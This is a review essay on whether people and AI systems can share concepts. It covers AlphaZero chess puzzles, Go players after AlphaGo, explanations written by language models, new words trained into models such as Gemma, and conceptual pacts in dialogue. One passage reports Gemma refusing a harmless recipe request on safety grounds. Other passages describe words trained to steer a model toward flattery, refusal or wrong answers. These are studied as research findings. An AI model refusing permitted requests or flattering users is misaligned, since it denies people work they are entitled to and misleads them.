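A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do, perhaps only slightly better. It doesn't show that people lack the concept, because grandmasters don't play everything they understand. A player may know that a sacrifice is sound and still avoid it against a dangerous opponent. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, and that judging novelty is partly subjective.

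### A bishop that takes a detour

One of their puzzles illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3.

The bishop ends up on the same square either way, but the detour has drawn a pawn that was sheltering Black's king forward to h6. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. White comes out ahead after this sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn had stayed on its starting square.

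In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to advance a pawn in front of White's king. Players normally avoid such an advance because it exposes the king, but here it gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals. They acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. One vector fits both, but it could represent several loosely related ideas rather than a single concept. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

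### The grandmasters' results

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

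| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In their 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues gave scores only as percentages. The fourth grandmaster's final score was 44 per cent, which is 7 out of 16. The published version lists it as 7 out of 15 but still reports an improvement of 6 percentage points, when 7 out of 15 would make it 9. The discrepancy barely affects the pooled score, which rises from 25 per cent to 46 or 47 per cent, depending on which figure is used.

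The published version also breaks the results down by concept. The grandmasters did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. They solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and even the most uniform changes that fit this breakdown give a standard error of about 0.32. With that error, a gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the true error could be larger. As a cruder check, if rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 concepts with a change would show a rise about 5 per cent of the time. The improvement is probably more than luck, but the evidence isn't strong.

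### Did they learn the concepts?

The experiment had no control group, so it can't show what caused the improvement. When Schut and colleagues taught networks, they compared prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for people, even though the network results had shown that prototypes can improve play in general.

The grandmasters may have learned only that the obvious move is usually wrong in these puzzles. A player who sees three plausible moves in every position and always chooses the most natural one would score zero if AlphaZero never chose that move. After seeing a dozen solutions, the same player could rule out the natural move and guess between the other two, which could raise the score to 50 per cent without any new concept.

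Schut and colleagues added this possibility to the published version. They reply that players this strong routinely look for surprising ideas, so a hint to do so should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is reasonable, but one of the four players found none of AlphaZero's moves in 12 attempts, so a hint could still have helped that player a lot.

The grandmasters were also given different puzzles before and after teaching, so that they couldn't answer from memory. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four in each set, a couple of easy ones could change the result for a concept.

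The scoring also gives a grandmaster no credit for finding a different move that is as good as AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is so much stronger than people that its move is nearly always good, but part of the gain could come from learning which of several equally good moves it tends to choose. Other researchers can check how often this might have happened, because the published version includes all the puzzles, though not the players' individual answers.

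A small change to the design would be more informative than adding more grandmasters. Each player could study one concept, then solve puzzles on that concept and on one they hadn't studied. If they improved equally on both, they would have learned something general about how AlphaZero plays. That might be useful to them, but it would not be evidence that they had acquired the concept in the vector. Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which seems right, because their method turns patterns inside a network into lessons that elite players found novel and could partly use.

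### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data, though nobody designed it as a teaching experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to judge the 5.8 million professional moves in its records:

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 per cent, the player's decision scores 97. Average decision quality barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, then rose sharply once superhuman programs appeared. The estimates allow for differences between players, so the arrival of stronger professionals doesn't explain the rise.

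Players also began to make novel moves earlier in the game. The researchers called a move novel if it produced a sequence that no earlier game in their records contained. Before the programs arrived, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which almost closed the gap.

The players might have improved simply by memorising the programs' favourite moves, so the researchers tested this in several ways. About 60 per cent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that is new to the records. Players also responded better when an opponent had just deviated from the program's preferred line. The researchers then added 600,000 computer moves to the records, dated just before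 AlphaGo's victory, so that copying them would no longer count as novel, but the increase in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only recited long sequences, but they don't rule out memorising shorter ones. A professional could learn a good sequence for one corner of the board and reuse it in games where the rest of the board is new. A player could also copy another program's move when KataGo ranks that move second. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing more patterns instead of learning new concepts, if the two can be clearly separated in Go.

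The timing is the best evidence that the programs improved human play, because a gradual change, such as better training for young players, wouldn't produce a sudden improvement after decades of flat results. Records of when each player gained access to a strong program would help test this, since players who got one later should also have improved later. It is much harder to tell from the timing what the players learned. They may have absorbed the programs' ideas about which positions are good, or they may have seen that unconventional moves can work and then explored for themselves. Lee's reaction fits the second account, since he said that AlphaGo made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. The researchers leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

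Neither account depends on Schut and colleagues' methods. Go professionals improved by studying programs' moves and evaluations, without anyone extracting a concept from a network. Concept discovery would justify the extra work only if it taught people more than they would learn by spending the same hours with an ordinary program.

### A standard for machines that teach

That comparison resembles a test that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. He defined a weak learner as one that predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that a person could read. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, and they must then perform better than people who studied the same data on their own.

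Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned the standard into something measurable. Let E be a set of examples, M(E) the rule that a machine learns from them, and S a group of people. C is the average accuracy with which such people classify new cases after a brief look at the material. The machine passes if:

C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E)

The machine in their experiment learned rules as short logic programs. One rule defines X as a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The researchers disguised this relation as a made-up chemistry problem so that participants wouldn't recognise it. People who saw only the examples failed to work out the rule, while people who received the machine's rule applied it correctly.

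This study has the control group that the chess study lacks, but it taught a concept people already had, presented in an unfamiliar form. People may find it easier to follow a rule when it matches something they already know. In a separate experiment, 78 students answered questions about logic programs for family relations. For the program that defined "ancestor", students who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 correct answers out of 7, while those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. Some students may simply have been better at both tasks. If recognition does help, concepts that only machines have will be harder to teach, because people won't recognise them.

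The chess study doesn't quite fit Michie's scheme, because the grandmasters never received a rule. They saw solved examples that the machine had selected because they were related. The equivalent control would be a grandmaster who studied the same number of AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Few people can read logic programs, and vectors need to be explained. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that people may learn faster from superhuman systems now that models can justify their actions in English. That seems plausible, but an experiment in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from explanations that language models had written.

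The researchers taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to split the possible locations in half with each test. If any of eight components could be faulty, a test that separates four from the other four provides one bit of information, while testing a single component provides 0.54 bits. They scored each choice by how much information it provided relative to the best test available.

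A machine learned a halving strategy as a set of logic programs, and language models rewrote these as ordinary prose. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 studied without an explanation, 62 received the models' explanations and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone got feedback while practising. They then chose which tests to use in three kinds of problem where the halving strategy works: circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

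The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem. The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. On the circuits, those given the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than those who had studied alone, while the models' explanations still made no difference. This result is only a lead to follow up, because the researchers divided the participants after the planned analysis had found no significant differences. For pipes and lists, the advantage appeared only after they divided people again by reading time, and for pipes only on the harder problems.

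The ratings are more worrying than the missing benefit. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated explanations of this kind above the plainer templates that experts had written for earlier experiments, in which people did learn. Ai and colleagues suspect that the models wrote too much. The experts stated the core rule briefly, whereas the models' texts were well organised but long, and may have been harder to absorb than the problem was to solve. The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so current models might teach better. The result is still a reason to test explanations on learners before trusting a model's ratings of them.

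Models may be more useful as stand-ins for learners than as judges. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) starts from an experiment in which Warren and colleagues taught non-experts to make predictions about blood alcohol. People who saw what would have changed the result, such as one drink fewer, were right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for those who read about causes and 59.0 per cent for the control group. When 14 AI models took the learners' place in an adapted version, eight ranked the three conditions in the same order as people had. Guessing would produce that order for only two or three of the 14, so the agreement was better than chance. But results from models with similar training aren't independent, and the training data could have included accounts of the original experiment.

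The controlled experiments all taught things that some people already knew: what a grandparent is, how to halve a list of suspects, and how drinking affects the blood. Schut and colleagues taught something that was probably at least partly new, but without a control. A controlled experiment that taught something new would give much better evidence about whether people can acquire concepts that only machines have.

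### Feedback

Learners also need a way to find out when the AI is right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. Only 10 of the studies gave participants the correct answer after each case. The researchers compared each person–AI team's performance with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and expressed the difference in units close to a standard deviation.

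| Studies with AI explanations | Team's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

When people got explanations but never learned the correct answers, the teams did worse than the better partner would have done alone. With feedback, they tended to do better, though the interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain this result. The studies also measured how well people made decisions with the AI system's help, not how well they did afterward without it.

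Chess and Go players get feedback from every game they lose, which may be one reason they can learn from a program that gives no explanations. But feedback isn't enough. Everyone in the circuit experiment got it during practice, and the people who also read a language model's explanation did no better than those who worked out the strategy themselves.

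## New words for concepts that people and models do not share

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had no names for the ideas behind them, which would have made those ideas hard to discuss or ask about. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want to give such concepts new words, or neologisms, that people and language models can both use. Researchers have since taught models a range of new words, but have done much less to find out whether people can learn such words.

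### How a model learns a new word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a numerical code for each token, called an embedding, and bases all its later calculations on those codes. Hewitt and colleagues add a word by giving it a new embedding, without altering the rest of the model.

1. They add a new token to the vocabulary and give it a starting code, either random or copied from an existing word.
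2. They put the token into ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu. Give me a ~short answer." Each prompt comes with a preferred response that fits the concept and a rejected one that doesn't.
3. They adjust the token's code until the model favours the preferred responses, and change nothing else.

With E for the new word's code, x for a prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the objective is:

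choose E to minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss L that worked best has two terms:

L = −log σ(β × rise in the preferred response's lead) − log σ(β × rise in its log-probability)

The lead is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and both rises are measured from before training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply that value changes with each rise. The loss starts at 1.39. If β is 0.2 and training raises the lead by 10 and the preferred response's log-probability by 5, the loss falls to 0.44. The second term falls only when the preferred response becomes more probable. It is needed because the lead could also grow if both responses became less probable and the rejected one fell faster.

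Because the rest of the model stays fixed, it treats any prompt without the new word exactly as it did before.

### A word or a soft prompt?

Soft prompting, an older method, also trains codes for a fixed model, but it puts them in front of every input. Users instead put a new word inside a sentence, so they can choose when to use it and how to combine it with other words, as in "not ~short" or "~short but friendly".

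Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, tested whether it matters where trained codes appear in a prompt. They first trained a small model to carry out operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each. They then taught it new operations, including one that shifts the digits to the right and turns 472 into 247. In one version, they put 20 trained codes at the front of the prompt, and in the other, they replaced the operation's name with 20 codes. Both versions were almost perfect on the pairs of operations they had trained on. When the new operation was combined with one it had not been paired with in training, only the codes that replaced the name succeeded consistently.

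### Length, variety and "good"

In their first experiments, Hewitt and colleagues asked an early version of Gemma, a small Google model, to ensure that an answer had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000. Its answers never met these limits. When the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word trained on answers of the right length, many more did.

Another word stood for variety. A stronger model had written the training examples by reading its earlier answers to a question and then giving a different answer. In the test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten guesses 69 per cent of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 per cent chance. With the word in the prompt, its guesses were far more varied. The training questions were general requests, so the word had some effect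 on a different kind of task from those in its training.

The third word was meant to convey a concept in the opposite direction, from the model to people. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers. The researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, so the new word should capture what Gemma counts as good. Gemma then gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers it wrote when asked to be "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when asked to be "extremely not" good. The gap is small partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The researchers made this small discovery about Gemma by reading the answers and scores. They didn't compare the new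 word with the ordinary word "good", which might have produced the same gap.

### Seven words for Gemma

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B. For each of seven concepts, a stronger model answered 700 questions three times, following a plain instruction such as "Be as concise as possible." These answers served as the target, and Gemma's usual answers as the rejected responses. The researchers then put 100 new questions to Gemma with the new word in the prompt, and measured how far it moved towards the target:

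gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) / (target score − usual score)

They scored the first four concepts by counting and used a language model to judge the rest. The last two columns show how well Gemma's own explanations of each word worked when they replaced the word.

| Concept | Usual score | Target score | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
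| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | 13% |
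| Average | | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Six of the seven words closed at least 95 per cent of the gap. The word for long answers raised their length only to about 1,040 words. Asking Gemma for "exceptionally extensive" answers instead was barely more effective, so the limit may be partly due to Gemma rather than the word.

### Asking the model what the word means

The researchers never gave Gemma a definition of any of these words, but they could ask it for one, which they call self-verbalization. For example, Gemma described answers of the "wrong" kind as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt" and compared them to "a digital shrug".

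A model can easily make up such an explanation, so the researchers replace the new word in the prompt with the explanation and measure how much of the gap it closes. They call this plug-in evaluation. The long descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, even though the model had seen only examples.

That figure probably overstates Gemma's ability to explain itself, though. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions used in the test after reading Gemma's replies to 12 questions. Each question also asked for an answer of the relevant kind, so the replies could display the behaviour as well as describe it. The researchers suspect that Gemini included "like" in one description because Gemma used the word so often in its replies. Gemini could have picked out compliments just as easily in the replies about flattery.

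An inaccurate explanation can also pass plug-in evaluation. The target answers for "wrong" contained factual errors or other serious flaws. The description included instructions for Gemma to reply with a random word or string of characters. It closed 127 per cent of the gap, more than the new word did, because a random string is a wrong answer. But someone who relied on the description would expect gibberish and might not notice a fluent answer with a false date in it. Plug-in evaluation shows that an explanation produces the behaviour the researchers chose to score, but two different concepts can produce the same scored behaviour.

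Another problem is that some of the single synonyms seem to describe where a word's code started more than what training added. The code for "short answers" started as a copy of the code for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The code for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the code for "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". But the code for long answers also started from "accurate", and Gemma gave "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy" as synonyms. Training each word from several starting points would show which synonyms belong to the concept. Hewitt acknowledges that nobody has worked out under what conditions self-verbalization happens.

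### The case of "lack"

In an early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. One was "lack", which they took for a failure but tested anyway. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to a single sentence. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The request also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

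Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym for the new word, meaning that the two look unrelated to people but have similar effects on models. Hewitt adds that "lack" matches the new word better than "single-sentence" does, because asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same clipped tone.

Gemma's full reply makes the result look less like insight. It presented the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then listed words with that meaning, including "no", "absence" and "void". Other nouns that Gemma generated in later tests also shortened its answers. Asking for a "text" answer cut them to 17.7 sentences, while asking for a "record" answer had no effect. Some of the effect of "lack" might come from putting an odd noun in that position, and testing a few hundred random nouns would show how much. The researchers also relied on their own judgment of what people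 would find odd, but someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it should be short.

The result still matters for words that people and models appear to share. "Lack" is an ordinary English word, and models' normal use of it gives users no reason to expect this effect. Someone could include such a word in an instruction without knowing what it would do. The effect also carried over from one Google model to another, so asking a second model to check the wording might not expose the problem.

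Conversely, a familiar word can help a model more than its definition does. Berthon and colleagues gave several models three examples of a logical operation and asked them to continue. Adding the name "XOR" helped more than adding a description of the operation, which outputs 1 when two bits differ. For the opposite operation, "XNOR", neither the name nor the description helped. A person who knew both definitions would treat the two names alike, but "XOR" is about 15 times more common than "XNOR" in recent text, so models have probably had more chance to learn how to use it.

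### Using several new words together

People can combine words in sentences they have never heard before, so new words should combine too. Hewitt and colleagues trained three new words together. One stood for short answers, another for answers with many numbers, and the third, "likely", for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. "Likely" is the study's closest example of a concept that only a machine has, because people can't see those probabilities.

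The new words were compared with five examples placed in Gemma's prompt. On "likely" alone, the new word succeeded 67 per cent of the time and the examples 28 per cent. On "short" alone, the examples did better, with 92 per cent against 74. When the request was for all three properties, the new words scored 0.48 and the examples 0.39, on a measure that is high only if all three succeed often. That advantage came entirely from "likely". In the same three-way request, the examples produced numerical answers 87 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the new words.

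New words that researchers train separately can interfere with each other. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught the model Mistral 7B the words "~short", for answers under 50 words, and "~kidmode", for answers that suit schoolchildren.

| Word | Gap closed alone | Gap closed with both words in the prompt |
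|---|---|---|
| ~short | 95.5% | 84.5% |
| ~kidmode | 69.2% | 23.4% |

The cause may be that both words had appeared in training only in the phrase "Give me a … answer". In the October 2025 study, words trained in this one phrase closed 101 per cent of the gap when the test used the same phrase, but 75 per cent in other phrasings and 52 per cent when two words appeared together. Training with 16 phrasings, some of them negative, raised the last two figures to 96 and 76 per cent. That training also lasted about ten times as long, so the variety of phrasings may not explain all of the improvement.

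Berthon and colleagues found the same pattern while keeping the number of examples fixed. They tested two new digit operations, each paired with an operation left out of training. The model got 36 and 46 per cent of these pairs right when the new operations had appeared only alone in training, and 85 and 72 per cent when they had appeared in combinations of up to three. With training on combinations, the model could even use separately learned words together. In a test with ordinary language, a Llama model learned one new word for "modus ponens" and another for "statistical syllogism", two forms of argument. It could then write short texts that used both, though it had never practised them together. Each of these "words" was a string of 20 codes, which can hold more information than the single code used in the other studies.

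A new word functions like an ordinary word if the model has encountered it in varied contexts, but more like an on/off switch for a behavior if it has appeared in only one phrase.

### Teaching models human concepts

These experiments clearly show that a model can learn a human concept from examples through one new word, at least when the concept concerns the length, style or content of an answer. They don't show that the word was necessary, because every concept in the seven-word table began as an English instruction, and English instructions usually work about as well. Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five subtler concepts, such as references to islands. On a scale from 0 to 2, the new words averaged 1.79 and plain descriptions 1.82. Park and colleagues found that a written instruction closed 94.8 per cent of the gap for short answers, about the same as "~short", and 85.7 per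 cent for child-friendly ones, well above "~kidmode". The case for new words depends on concepts like "likely", for which no good instruction exists.

Learning a concept from a description also has limits. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new word for "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact, using only 20 paragraphs that defined the term. They then asked a Llama model 1,000 factual questions.

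| Instruction | Correct | False | No answer | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Do not generate [new word] | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Do not generate hallucinations | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| Generate [new word] | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |

Like the ordinary word, the new word led the model to give fewer false answers. But it did so only by making the model answer less often. Correct answers fell at about the same rate as false ones, so although the model had learned what a hallucination is, it was no better at detecting its own.

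None of these studies tried a concept as subtle as *jeong*. Counting sentences would not show whether a model had understood it, and another language model might not judge this reliably. Korean speakers would have to judge whether the model applied the word as they do.

### New words that people coin

People keep inventing words that models have not been trained on. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested 21 models on recent Korean coinages. One of these words, *gapbunssa*, means a sudden awkward silence and combines one syllable from each of three words. The researchers collected 4,271 new words and worked out when each first appeared, so they could separate words older than a model's training data from newer ones. The table gives averages for the 13 commercial models.

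| Task | Older words | Newer words |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word, with no context | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define it after reading one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the missing word in a sentence from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% |

The eight models with public weights did worse on every task. Gemini 3 Flash did best at defining newer words without context, but scored only 25.8 per cent. Models also do poorly on words from the last months of their training data. Five models that the researchers followed year by year could define only 13 to 30 per cent of the words from the year their data ended.

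Models look much more capable on the third task than on the first. Even for words they couldn't define, they chose the right word to fill a gap in a sentence 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This is the opposite of the failure Mancoridis and colleagues described, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. Filling a gap may require only a rough idea of the topic, so it is weaker evidence of a shared concept than a definition is.

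Knowing what a word means also didn't always help models identify how people had formed it, for instance by shortening a phrase or joining two words. A correct definition raised the commercial models' accuracy at this by 10.8 percentage points for newer words but only 3.3 for older ones. The researchers suggest that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. When they gave a model the parts of a word it didn't know and asked it to coin one, in 82 per cent of cases it combined them by the same method people had used, though it seldom produced the same word.

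A single sentence raised correct definitions of newer words by 20 points without any training, which is useful for someone giving instructions. Strong models can also learn an invented word from the prompt. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a concept into the prompt, Gemma closed 46 per cent of the gap on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96 per cent. With a capable model, showing a few uses of a word may achieve most of the effect of training its code, but about two thirds of the newest Korean words would still lack a correct definition.

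### Have people learned a machine's concept this way?

The proposal was meant to help people and models learn from each other, but there is almost no evidence that people learn from models. In the neologism studies, results were scored by counts and language models, and no group of people had to learn and apply a new word. The researchers learned something about Gemma from the word for its idea of "good", but they never tested whether the word helped anyone predict which answers Gemma would prefer.

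Two other experiments come closer. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people read a model's description of a flag and picked the flag out of ten. They were right 85 per cent of the time when the model used natural wording, but 43 per cent when it used an efficient one-word code of its own. A GPT model did better than people with both. The participants had no chance to learn the code, so the result shows only that they couldn't guess it reliably. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), 45 people did learn made-up words such as "watopo" and then used them in a communication game. But the words stood for combinations of shape, colour and number, so people were learning new labels for concepts they already had.

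In their chess study, Schut and colleagues tried to teach people concepts that were probably new to them, but without using words. Nobody appears to have used new words to teach people such concepts.

Researchers could test whether a new word helps non-experts learn a model's concept. They could collect pairs of answers where the model's preference differs from most people's, and train a word on them. One group would study examples labelled with the new word, a second would study the same examples without the word, and a third would read a plain description of what the model prefers. All three would then predict the model's choices on new pairs. If the first group did best, the word would have helped people learn the concept. If the first two groups did equally well, people would have learned the concept from the examples, and the word would be only a convenient label. If the third group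 did best, existing vocabulary would have been enough, at least for that concept.

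## Settling what a concept means during conversation

Researchers train a new word into a model before anyone uses it. People more often settle what a word means while talking, and keep that meaning only as long as they need it. A person and a model could do the same without training, though the agreement would last only while the model had access to the conversation.

### Pacts between partners

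In 1996, the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark studied how people agree on what to call something during a conversation. One person described picture cards so that another could put them in order. When the cards included only one shoe, people usually called it "the shoe". When there were several shoes, they needed a narrower term, such as "the penny loafer". After the other shoes were removed, many people kept saying "penny loafer", although "shoe" would have been enough. They were more likely to go back to "shoe" if they got a new partner.

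People did not go back to "shoe" as soon as the other shoes were gone, even though the word would then have been enough to pick out the right card. Their choice of words also changed with a new partner, which habit alone would not explain. Brennan and Clark concluded that each pair had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement about how to think of the object. Two pairs had only about a 10 per cent chance of choosing the same term for the same object. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, add that even the same partners change their terms when the situation calls for a different way of seeing the object.

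### Automatic alignment

In *Why is conversation so easy?*, Garrod and Pickering (2004) explain agreement as a process that needs much less reasoning about the partner. They propose that people use the same mental representations to speak and to understand. Hearing a word or a sentence structure makes it more active in the listener's mind, so the listener is more likely to use it next. They call this interactive alignment.

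In one example, two players describe their positions in a maze. One says a box sticking out at the side is "like a right indicator". The other accepts this, and the first player soon calls another box "the right indicator" without explaining the phrase again.

Alignment at one level also strengthens alignment at others. People are more likely to say "the sheep that is red" after hearing "the goat that is red" than after "the door that is red", because sheep and goats are related in meaning. Garrod and Pickering think that small effects like this eventually align the partners' situation models, which represent the people and things they are talking about and where, when and why events happen.

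Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, object that this account ignores how flexibly people adapt to particular partners. The shoe experiment supports their objection, because someone who changes partners has heard "penny loafer" just as recently as someone who doesn't. Garrod and Pickering accept that people change their terms for new partners and that a speaker's goals can suppress alignment. The two accounts are therefore compatible if people repeat terms by default and change them when they have a reason to.

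According to the review in *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), people in earlier experiments copied a partner's wording more when they believed it was a computer, probably because they expected a computer to understand little. Someone who adopts a chatbot's wording may therefore be trying to help it understand rather than coming to share its concepts. In a 2025 experiment on spoken dialogue, however, people copied sentence structure less when they believed their partner was a computer.

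### Shared words or shared concepts?

Most measures of coordination count how often partners reuse each other's words or grammar. Rane and colleagues suggest two other measures for conversations between people and AI systems. Synergy measures how partners' behaviour fits together, and it predicted how well people jointly solved a problem. Complexity matching measures how much the dynamics of each partner's behaviour affect the other's, and it rose in friendly conversations and fell in arguments.

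That last result is a reason to doubt that complexity matching measures shared concepts. Garrod and Pickering point out that people have to understand each other even to argue. Two lawyers who disagree about whether someone broke a contract may have the same concept of a contract.

Sorting tasks are more direct. In Laskowski (2011), *The role of language in conceptual coordination*, pairs of people tried to sort items into the same categories. In the longest experiment, their categories generally became more alike only if they could see how their partner had grouped the items, not just the partner's labels. Across the experiments, people's words converged more than their categories did, and under a wider range of conditions. Talking freely helped pairs coordinate their categories, but any lasting effect was much weaker.

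In *Fine-tuning conceptual structure of referents through coordinated interaction*, Poncelet-Romaneli, Glasman and colleagues (2025) measured concepts through similarity ratings rather than wording. Participants rated the similarity of every pair among 12 tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, before and after a game in which they described the figures to a partner. Afterwards, partners' ratings were more alike than those of people who had played the game with different partners. This comparison controls for the familiarity with the figures that everyone gained by playing. The study was exploratory and had only 14 pairs of participants, but its design would also suit a person and a model.

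### Do language models form pacts?

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 42 pairs of people with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents in a tangram game. One partner described a figure, and the other had to find it among 20. To separate pacts between partners from vocabulary that anyone might use, the researchers also created mismatched pairs from descriptions of the same figure, at a similar stage of the game, by players who had never talked to each other.

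| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds solved | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Average length of a message | About 7 words | About 59 words |
| Content words late in the game, compared with the start | About 30% | About 90% |
| Messages with a shared term, real partners | About 20% | 98% |
| Messages with a shared term, mismatched partners | Very few | 98% |

People shortened their descriptions to labels such as "the batman", which they shared only with their partners. GPT-5 agents kept writing descriptions like "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". They used the same terms as their partners, but their terms matched those of strangers just as well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated without forming pacts.

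The last two rows are weaker evidence for this than they look. Nearly all messages that are 59 words long will contain some shared term, so the measure can't show real partners doing better. The two agents were also copies of one model with the same vocabulary, so they needed a pact less than two people, or a person and a model, would. The game gave them no reason to be brief, and they described each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. The agents' failure to shorten their descriptions is more convincing evidence, because people already used fewer words the second time they described a figure.

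Other studies that Wang and colleagues review had similar results. Hua and Artzi (2024) found that models understood a partner's increasingly short descriptions but didn't shorten their own. Shaikh and colleagues found that models tend to presume common ground instead of building it. But Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) trained models to form conventions by rewarding both success and short messages. Models' failure to form pacts may therefore be due more to what developers reward than to what models can learn.

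A system could also keep explicit records of pacts. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a model for the tangram game that keeps separate lists for pacts that a pair has settled, is still negotiating or has ruled out.

### Alignment Games

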